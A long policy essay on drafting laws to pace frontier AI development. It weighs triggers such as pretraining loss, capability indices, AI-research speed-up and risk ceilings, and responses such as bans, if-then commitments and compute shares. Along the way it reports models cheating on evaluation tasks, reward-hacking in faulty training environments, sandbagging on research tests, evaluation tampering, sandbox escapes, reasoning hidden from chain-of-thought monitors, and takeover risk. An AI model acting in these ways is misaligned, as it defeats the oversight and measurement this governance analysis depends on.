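He expects new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not say that the limit should lie there. Models may be close to that range. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Another improvement of the same size would bring the next model to 0.703.

He lists four weaknesses himself:

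- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its loss unchanged.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible. Text is never completely predictable, and as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

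The unknown floor is the most awkward of these for a drafter, because an error of 0.01 in setting the limit could matter much more at 0.70 than it did at 0.90. Choosing the limit would be hard in any case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who publishes as thezvi.)

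Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens usually gives a higher loss per token, even for an equally good model, because each token contains more to predict. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data.

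He also points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that over the same period, the programming tasks OpenAI's models could complete went from those that take a human programmer about 4 minutes to those that take about 6 hours. A limit based only on loss would have captured almost none of this improvement.

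Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November. In their statement, they call perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared standards. They say the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. But they give no number for that threshold, and they accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. The proposal names a measure, but it remains a standard rather than a rule until somebody specifies a number, a test text and a milestone.

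### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit.

First, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from 机器之心's account. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so we can only use it to compare models from the same company.

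| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
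| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

The 2026 Claude models fit Pachocki's view better. Each fall in loss came with a higher score, except that the August internal model scored below Opus 5.5. Loss may therefore predict capability fairly well as long as a company's later training stays similar, but less well when the method changes, as it did with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. There is also evidence that the relationship between loss and capability shifted during 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling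 roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, while the capability index had not sped up as much.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that loss is easy to game. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Each of these can make the loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Engineers under a limit would have ordinary reasons to prefer such methods, even if they didn't intend to cheat. Customers never see the loss, so a worse figure would do the company almost no harm. By contrast, the company can lower a general capability score only by making its product worse or lying about it, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks an audit would catch the lie more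 easily.

An embedded evaluator could deal with false reports and drifting test formats by running an agreed text through the pretrained model. The evaluator would find it much harder to show that a company had picked a training method because of its effect on the loss.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could make development more dangerous, because companies might respond by pretraining smaller models and using much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat to raise its score. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

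Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four recent models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with larger and stronger pretraining behaved better. He accepts that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour, and with only four models from one company, the effect of pretraining cannot be separated from their other differences.

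OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Kaplan acknowledges this, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. But he expects stronger pretraining to produce stronger monitors too. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives sandbox escapes and tampering with evaluations as examples of what those monitors could look for. The audit scores provide little evidence about whether monitors will keep up with the models.

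Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far humans remain involved. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so the two disagree mainly about which measure should have a hard limit. The evidence so far favors Kaplan, because the o3 and GPT-4.5 figures, which come from OpenAI's own curve, show that the limit would stop the wrong model.

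### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do measure risk more directly than compute or loss, and some target a particular danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. To test for this capability, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Such a trial is about as close to the real danger as a test can safely get, but it takes time, and each kind of harm needs its own trial.

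Results from general tests are quicker to compare. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It looks like an ideal trigger because a law could require additional safeguards for any model with a horizon of, for example, 24 hours or more.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model cheated. The first estimate would put the model below a 24-hour limit and the other two would put it above. Counting a cheated task as a failure lowers the estimate, so a developer that wanted to stay below the limit would benefit from its model's cheating, while counting it as a success treats cheating as proof of ability. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

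An honest model's ability can be just as hard to measure. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show where its ability ended. A few months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours and was near the most METR could measure without new tasks. A test that works well on weak models can therefore fail just as models become strong enough for the limit to matter.

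A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate, so a law that didn't specify the rate would leave that choice to whoever ran the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. An attacker trying to steal a model's weights may need to succeed only once, so even 50% might be too high a bar for that risk. Someone who relies on a model to run a laboratory may need far more than 80%.

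A broader index has narrower intervals, though still wide compared with the differences between models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives these scores:

| Model | Release | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70 to 159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10 to 161.24 |
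| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95 to 164.88 |

A limit of 157 would fall inside the intervals of the first three models. A law that used the central estimate would first apply to GPT-5.4 Pro, while one that used the upper end of the interval, out of caution, would have applied almost three months earlier, to GPT-5.2 Pro.

Who calculates the index also matters. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48, while Anthropic's internal version gives it 169.9. The gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. The two versions may use different benchmarks, scales or test settings, so neither score is necessarily wrong. In Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI's models, Claude ran in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models ran in their public one. A statute would have to specify the version, the settings and the tester, or each developer could choose the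 ones that suited it.

Kaplan is right that companies have little reason to weaken a product to score badly on tests of general ability, but his argument is less convincing for particular dangers. Hardly any customers pay for help with pathogens, so a developer could train a model to fail questions about them without losing sales. Sometimes this would be a safeguard. But if a little further training or a clever prompt brought the ability back, the test would have missed it. The tester therefore needs a version of the model without its refusals, and enough time and computing power to find out the most it can do.

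The other weakness is that nobody can test a finished model until after it is trained. A drafter can partly avoid this by using the last model's test results to decide what the developer must do before training the next one, though the next model may well be a much bigger advance than the last one was.

### The speed of AI research

Kaplan's proposal also includes a measure of how much AI speeds up its own development. This tracks the danger that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check the results. The speed-up is hard to judge from public models, because a company's best systems may be months from release.

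METR published the most serious attempt at such a measurement on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If a law took effect when the pace of progress doubled, this estimate would be right at the threshold, and the interval would be too wide to show whether the threshold had been crossed.

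Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a limit in words, "dramatic acceleration", which worked no better. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already. Anthropic's McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings, but said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

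Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is fair and would apply to almost any developer. A regulator that used this trigger would need its own access to the evidence, and the public would have to trust the regulator.

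### Estimates of risk

The most direct trigger would be the risk itself. A law might require a developer to stop if the chance of a mass-casualty accident in the next year exceeded 1 in 10,000. In theory this passes the first test, because the rule would measure exactly what the lawmaker cares about.

The estimated probability of an accident fails most of the other tests for a good measure. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, no measurement can show which is right, because the accident has never happened and so has no observed frequency. The probability also depends on who uses the model, how well the safeguards work and what a rival releases next month, so two developers could report the same figure after making quite different assumptions. A company could also game the rule easily, by changing an assumption to lower the estimate without changing the model.

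Outside reviewers can improve such estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review is careful, but it evaluates an argument, so another competent reviewer could read the same documents and disagree. Nobody could say on which date the risk had passed a limit.

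Risk estimates are therefore more useful for assessing models a rule already covers than for deciding which models it covers. Once a model crosses a measurable threshold and the rule applies, the developer can set out its risk estimate and assumptions in a safety case for others to challenge.

### How a proxy loses its purpose

A rule's proxy can fail to serve the lawmaker's purpose because of careless drafting or an unforeseen change in technology, making the rule useless or even harmful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) calls this general failure "governance misspecification." The name comes from AI safety research, where a system trained on a badly chosen reward may learn to earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

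For example, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to protect copyright owners from perfect digital copies. The Act required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a system to prevent copying from copies. Its definitions suited the digital tape machines of the time and left out computer hard drives. A few years later, Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that took its music from a computer, and the recording industry sued. In *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio because the player copied from a hard drive. The Act continued to apply to tape machines while music copying moved to computers.

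The 10²⁶ threshold has a similar weakness. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that nested proxies easily drift from their purpose. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning have weakened the link between compute and capability. The link between capability and risk can also weaken, for example when one of two equally capable models is much better protected against theft. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would be worse than the Audio Home Recording Act, because it would push developers towards the more dangerous method.

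Using several triggers reduces the problem, but the effect depends heavily on how the law combines them. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model if it passed either the compute threshold or the capability threshold, so capable models that needed little compute were still covered. The final version replaced the capability threshold with a training cost of $100 million and required a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds. When a law requires a model to meet every condition, each added condition can exclude more models.

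A drafter worried about missing dangerous models should therefore have the law cover any model that meets either trigger. A fairly low compute threshold could decide which developers have to run tests and report the results, including the loss, to the regulator. Capability results could then trigger the heavier duties, provided the law specifies the success rate, how to treat cheating, the test settings, and which end of the confidence interval counts. This would make the law longer and give testers more work. But a mistake in the compute threshold would matter less, because it would lead to some unnecessary testing or miss a model that the capability trigger might still cover.

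| Candidate | Tracks the risk | Known in time | Outsiders can verify | Comparable | Costly to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly; misses better algorithms and inference | Yes, before training | Largely, with access to chip records | Yes | Fairly |
| Pretraining loss | Partly; misses reinforcement learning | Yes, during pretraining | Only with access to the pretrained model | Not yet | No |
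| General capability tests | Fairly well | Late, after training | Yes for released models; others need inside access | If the law fixes the settings | Yes |
| Tests for particular dangers | Well, for the danger tested | Late, and slow to run | Only with access to a version without refusals | If testers use the same protocol | Less so |
| Speed-up of AI research | Well, for loss of control over AI development | Partly; estimates lag and are wide | Hardly, without internal data | Poorly | Unclear |
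| Estimates of risk | In principle, exactly | Nobody can observe it directly | Only the reasoning | No | No |

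## Setting what happens when the limit is reached

A developer whose model reaches the limit needs to know what it must do next. The simplest laws require the same response no matter how far the model exceeds the limit, while more responsive laws require more as the measured danger grows. A responsive law imposes fewer unnecessary requirements when the danger is small, but it depends more on accurate measurement.

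### A flat ban

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause work on "advanced AI". Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

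The pause would start immediately and end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also need to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

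The permanent ban is much harder to apply than the pause, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance, while the ban requires someone to compare the system with human beings. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. When they introduced the bill, the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A system that equals good professionals in a dozen fields might meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition specifies which domains count or which people the system is compared with.

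The bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test this directly, so the department would have to infer it from lesser abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These characteristics are easier to test for, but a ban on any system capable of deceiving people might cover models already on sale. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign the department should watch for.

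Supporters of a ban doubt that regulators can do anything subtler. In an essay reported by Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. They say companies would then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, also support the bill, though it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

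Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. His first reason depends on what other countries do, and Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The uncertainty that Westover and Sheffield describe also applies to a ban, since a regulator that cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones would stop both with a pause based on compute.

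Another weakness is that the end of the pause depends on how quickly the government hires staff and writes rules, not on whether AI has become safer. The pause would end while the danger remained if the department quickly wrote weak rules, and it could outlast the danger if the department never filled its posts. Sanders had already proposed a ban with an even less certain end. *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes a bill that would halt all new AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly lifts the moratorium. A drafter who wants a pause could instead tie its end to its purpose, for example by ending it when a monitoring method passes an agreed test.

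### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a contingent rule triggered by a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if it needs time to provide them. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does.

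Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so allow many more people to make them. The commitment has four parts:

- The tripwire. The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
- Deployment. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that make even a determined user reliably fail to get this advice.
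- Storage. The developer may keep the model only where a terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain the weights.
- The fallback. A developer that cannot do these things must not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

The developer has to meet both the deployment and the storage conditions because refusals alone do not protect the public. Users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets around its refusals, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training. A company that published the weights of such a model would therefore break the storage condition even if the model refused every dangerous request.

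The developer can test the finished model only once it has the weights, so it may discover that it is already violating the storage condition. Karnofsky says the developer would probably have to pause when it sees warning signs that the tripwire is near. A law would need to define those signs as well as the tripwire. For example, it could require the stronger security once novices working with the model complete half the steps of a simulated attack, and set the tripwire at a higher level.

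"Substantial chance", "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" all have to be interpreted, so the example is less of a fixed rule than it looks. If the drafter leaves these terms undefined, the company or the regulator will decide what they mean when a valuable model is waiting for release, which is when both are under the most pressure to be lenient. If the law instead set the tripwire at 20% of novices succeeding with the model's help, the threshold could still be wrong, but everyone would know before the trial which results would cross it.

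A single tripwire also gives small measurement errors large consequences. If the limit is 20%, a model that scores 19% needs no additional protections and one that scores 21% needs the full set, although a trial with a few dozen people could easily give either result for the same model. Using several tripwires, with stricter requirements at each one, reduces the problem. Karnofsky describes a version of OpenAI's safety framework, in use in 2024, with two main steps. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

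The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, applies the if-then idea to automating AI research. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace this work. Under the institute's proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research.

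The resources could go to serving customers and building new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. That research could focus on the models themselves or on society's resilience, such as better defences against engineered viruses. Karnofsky's commitment requires a company to protect a dangerous model or hold it back, whereas this proposal changes what the company works on next. The Institute for Progress expects that AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. It objects to a ban on data centres because a ban would slow AI research and also deprive other useful work of computing power.

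The proposal has no numbers yet. The Institute for Progress's open questions include which activities to pace and how far the government should steer the freed resources. In the think tank's report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, but they recommend preparing now so that pacing is possible if the danger appears.

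If the government used an incentive, such as a tax on risky research, a company would carry on whenever it expected the research to earn more than the tax cost. That may happen often if the research could put the company ahead of all its rivals. A law that caps the computing power a company may use for research gives more certainty about the amount of research, but less about what the restriction will cost.

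### A pause and minimum shares of compute

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several such restrictions. The group calls them tentative and says it spent most of a week on them. The group would start with the simplest option and move to more demanding ones as the government learns how to run them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use their computing power only for external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. Any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do this with almost no preparation, because auditors would not have to judge anyone's research. Companies could still generate training data before the pause to use afterwards,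 and their staff could keep looking for ways to run models more cheaply.

A company could resume some training under the next option, which sets two minimum shares:

| Use of computing power | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | at least 70% |
| Published safety research | at least 25% |
| Everything else, including training and capabilities research | at most 5% |

Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures. The 70% share makes the restriction easier to bear by keeping revenue coming in, but a company could try to turn its service to customers into research. For example, it might pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, then buy the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

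The 25% share raises a different difficulty, because most research improves both safety and capability. A regulator who knows less than the company can hardly tell which purpose an experiment serves. AI Futures Project would avoid the question by requiring the company to publish the results. A company that used this computing power to make its models stronger would then be paying for research that also helped every competitor.

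However, publication can make the safety research less useful. If a company has to publish all its code, it may keep its newest methods out of the experiments, and researchers may learn little about its newest models. AI Futures Project suggests starting the share at 5%, which would do little harm even if the company used all of it to improve capabilities. Companies would publish their results and most of their code, with exceptions approved in advance for details such as a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The government would raise the share towards 25% once the arrangement was advancing safety without advancing capabilities much.

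Even so, AI Futures Project expects published safety research to improve capabilities somewhat. It models this as equivalent to using another 5% of computing power for capabilities research. The two minimum shares together would then have about the same effect as a single requirement to use 90% for outside customers.

The shares also don't specify a total amount of computing power. If a company's stock of chips doubles in a year, 5% of the new stock provides as much computing power as 10% of the old one. Better algorithms also let researchers get more from the same chips.

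### Why a constant share slows the wrong stage

AI Futures Project itself points out a more serious problem with a constant share: most of the added time comes while models are still relatively weak. Suppose a limit cuts the speed of research to a third. An early stage that would have taken twelve months now takes thirty-six, so the limit adds two years. A later stage, in which AI systems do most of the research, might have taken one month at full speed and now takes three, so the limit adds only two months when models are most dangerous.

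AI Futures Project also thinks time is more useful at the later stage, because AI systems will then be good enough to help with safety research and governance. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If the United States uses most of that year to slow work on weak models, it will have little left for strong ones.

There are still reasons to slow down early. While security is poor, a foreign company can steal an American model or train its own on the model's answers, so keeping models weak for longer limits what it can take. An early start also gives auditors practice, and a government that waits for the perfect moment may miss it or change its mind. Members of AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all favour trying a moderate version immediately.

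They agree on aggressive pacing at about the stage they call Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. This is a poor trigger for a law because no company will ever face that choice, so nobody can observe which option it would choose. Their median forecasts for reaching Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

A law could deal with the timing by raising the required share as models become more capable. AI Futures Project recommends doing this using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another of its options would restrict which models companies may use for AI research, for example to those at least nine months old. This restriction would have its largest effect when progress is fast.

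### A ceiling on assessed risk

AI Futures Project regards all these measures as proxies for the real aim, reducing risk. It would prefer to limit risk directly, if the government could run such a system well. Several embedded evaluators would each estimate the chance that a company's work causes a catastrophe in a given future period. The government would require the company to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a ceiling (the group's example is 1% a month).

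This would reward a company for anything that makes its work safer, including measures that do not slow it down. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor could withdraw the model, add monitoring and continue with other work. Under a limit on compute shares, withdrawing the model would bring it no closer to compliance. Companies might even agree to use safer methods that need ten times as much computing power, because doing so would lower each company's assessed risk.

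The 1% comes from an example in which AI would take eighteen months at full speed to go from Automated Coder to outperforming the best human experts at almost all mental work. The assumed chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period is 75% without the ceiling and about 40% with it. If n companies each run a risk r every month for m months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is

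1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵐ

With three companies, eighteen months and a 1% risk per company per month, this gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, which is consistent with the stated target of about 40%.

But the period lasts eighteen months only at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow companies down. If it added a year, there would be 90 company-months of risk instead of 54, and the total risk would rise to about 60%. Five companies over the original eighteen months would give the same result. Keeping the total at 40% over 90 company-months would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. A drafter should therefore set the total acceptable risk first and then divide it among companies and months, because a monthly ceiling for each company lets the total grow as companies or months are added.

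The calculation overstates the total if companies would fail together, for example because they all use the same faulty training method. AI Futures Project also notes that the early months may be less risky, in which case the ceiling could exceed 1% in the worst months without changing the average.

Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A steady risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the harm would be far worse than the loss of an aircraft. The group chose 1% because it doubts that companies could get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China, so anyone who rejects that constraint has little reason to accept the figure.

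The way the government combines the estimates could decide the outcome. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%. The company fails if the government uses the average, 1.8%, but passes easily if it uses the middle estimate, 0.3%. Averaging lets one very worried assessor stop a company almost alone, but using the middle estimate means ignoring her even if she is the only one who has noticed the problem.

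AI Futures Project accepts that its ceiling needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies. It also accepts that a hostile government could misuse the ceiling more easily than a compute limit. Westover and Sheffield's doubts about judging a model's future dangers apply to these assessors too. AI Futures Project cites METR's existing assessments as a step in the right direction, but notes that the risk report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

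Lawmakers can also limit risk without a number. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Obernolte's House office, defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk relative to the anticipated benefits of frontier AI. This avoids false precision, but someone must still weigh a possible medical breakthrough against a possible catastrophe, and two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions.

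### A formula that reacts to conditions

Central banks have long had a model for a requirement that moves with conditions. In *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993), the economist John Taylor proposed this formula for the Federal Reserve's short-term interest rate:

i = π + 2 + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the previous year, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its trend. With output on trend, the formula gives 4% when inflation is 2% and 5.5% when inflation is 3%. The interest rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and the economy slows.

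Anyone with the two measurements can calculate the formula's recommended interest rate and compare it with the rate the central bank set. Taylor found that the formula fitted the Federal Reserve's decisions between 1987 and 1992 well, apart from episodes such as the stock market crash of 1987. He did not want officials to follow it mechanically, because he thought no formula could cover everything they need to consider.

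A counterpart for AI could set the minimum share of computing power that a company must use for outside customers. The following version is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed its numbers apart from the starting point of 70%:

required share = 70% + 2 percentage points × (g − 10)

In this formula, g is the number of points the best models' score on a capability index has risen in the past year. The share stays between 70% and 100%.

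| Measured growth (points a year) | Required share | Left for all other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 70% | 30% |
| 13 | 76% | 24% |
| 16 | 82% | 18% |
| 19 | 88% | 12% |
| 25 or more | 100% | 0% |

As progress speeds up, the formula automatically reduces the computing power companies have for research, and at 25 points a year it becomes a pause. The restriction is tightest when models are improving fastest, which corrects part of the problem with a constant share. The formula would leave no room for a separate 25% share for safety research once growth exceeded 12.5 points, so a drafter who wants both would have to reduce one of them.

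Suppose that true growth is 16 points but the index can be wrong by 3 points in either direction. The required share could then be anything from 76% to 88%, leaving between 24% and 12% for research. The company might therefore get twice as much computing power for research at one extreme as at the other.

The Taylor rule had the same problem. Taylor had calculated its recommendations from revised figures. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), the economist Athanasios Orphanides recalculated them from the figures the Federal Reserve had at the time, and the results were considerably different. A central bank that followed the rule exactly would therefore have set interest rates that looked wrong once the revised figures came out.

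The gap between output and its trend was especially hard to measure because nobody observes the trend. In other work, Orphanides argued that American officials in the 1970s greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce, and that this helps to explain why they let inflation rise. Suppose that inflation is 6% and output is exactly on trend. The Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 10%. If officials believe that output is 6% below trend, the rule gives 7%, which encourages borrowing when they should be restraining it.

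Measurements of AI progress are at least as uncertain. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The result of a formula would have depended on whose index the law named.

Epoch AI's figures show how much the measurement period matters. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the score rose by 6.6 points in about four months, or 20 points a year. At that rate, the illustrative formula would require a share of 90%. But each score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points in either direction, so the rise is uncertain by about 3.7 points if the errors are independent. That is 11 points when scaled up to a year, so the required share could be anywhere between 70% and 100%.

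Measuring over a full year would keep the error near 3.7 points, but the formula would react more slowly. If growth jumped from 16 to 32 points a year, after three months a twelve-month measurement would show only 20 points and require 90%, while a four-month measurement would show 28 points and require a full pause. A drafter could also make the formula less sensitive, for example by adding 1 percentage point for each point of growth instead of 2. Monetary economists often recommend a weaker reaction when the data are poor. But with AI, a weak reaction to a real acceleration could do permanent harm, so a less sensitive formula makes sense only if the minimum share is already fairly strict.

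AI Futures Project expects some companies to try to influence the measurement too, by making their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the models further on such tasks and by checking the company's research for signs that it had trained them to fail. If the formula used each company's own growth, a weak company catching up would also face tighter limits than a leader whose models were already more dangerous. The growth of the industry's best models is a better basis, although one company's advance would then restrict all the others.

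### Matching the response to the measurement

When regulators can check how companies use their chips but cannot tell which models are dangerous, the most they can reliably enforce is a pause or fixed compute shares. Both will restrict harmless work, so they suit an emergency or a limited period while the government develops better tests. The permanent ban on superintelligence is just as inflexible, but it does not belong with these options because it depends on a broad comparison between people and machines. Nobody has yet made such a comparison precise enough to justify a prison sentence.

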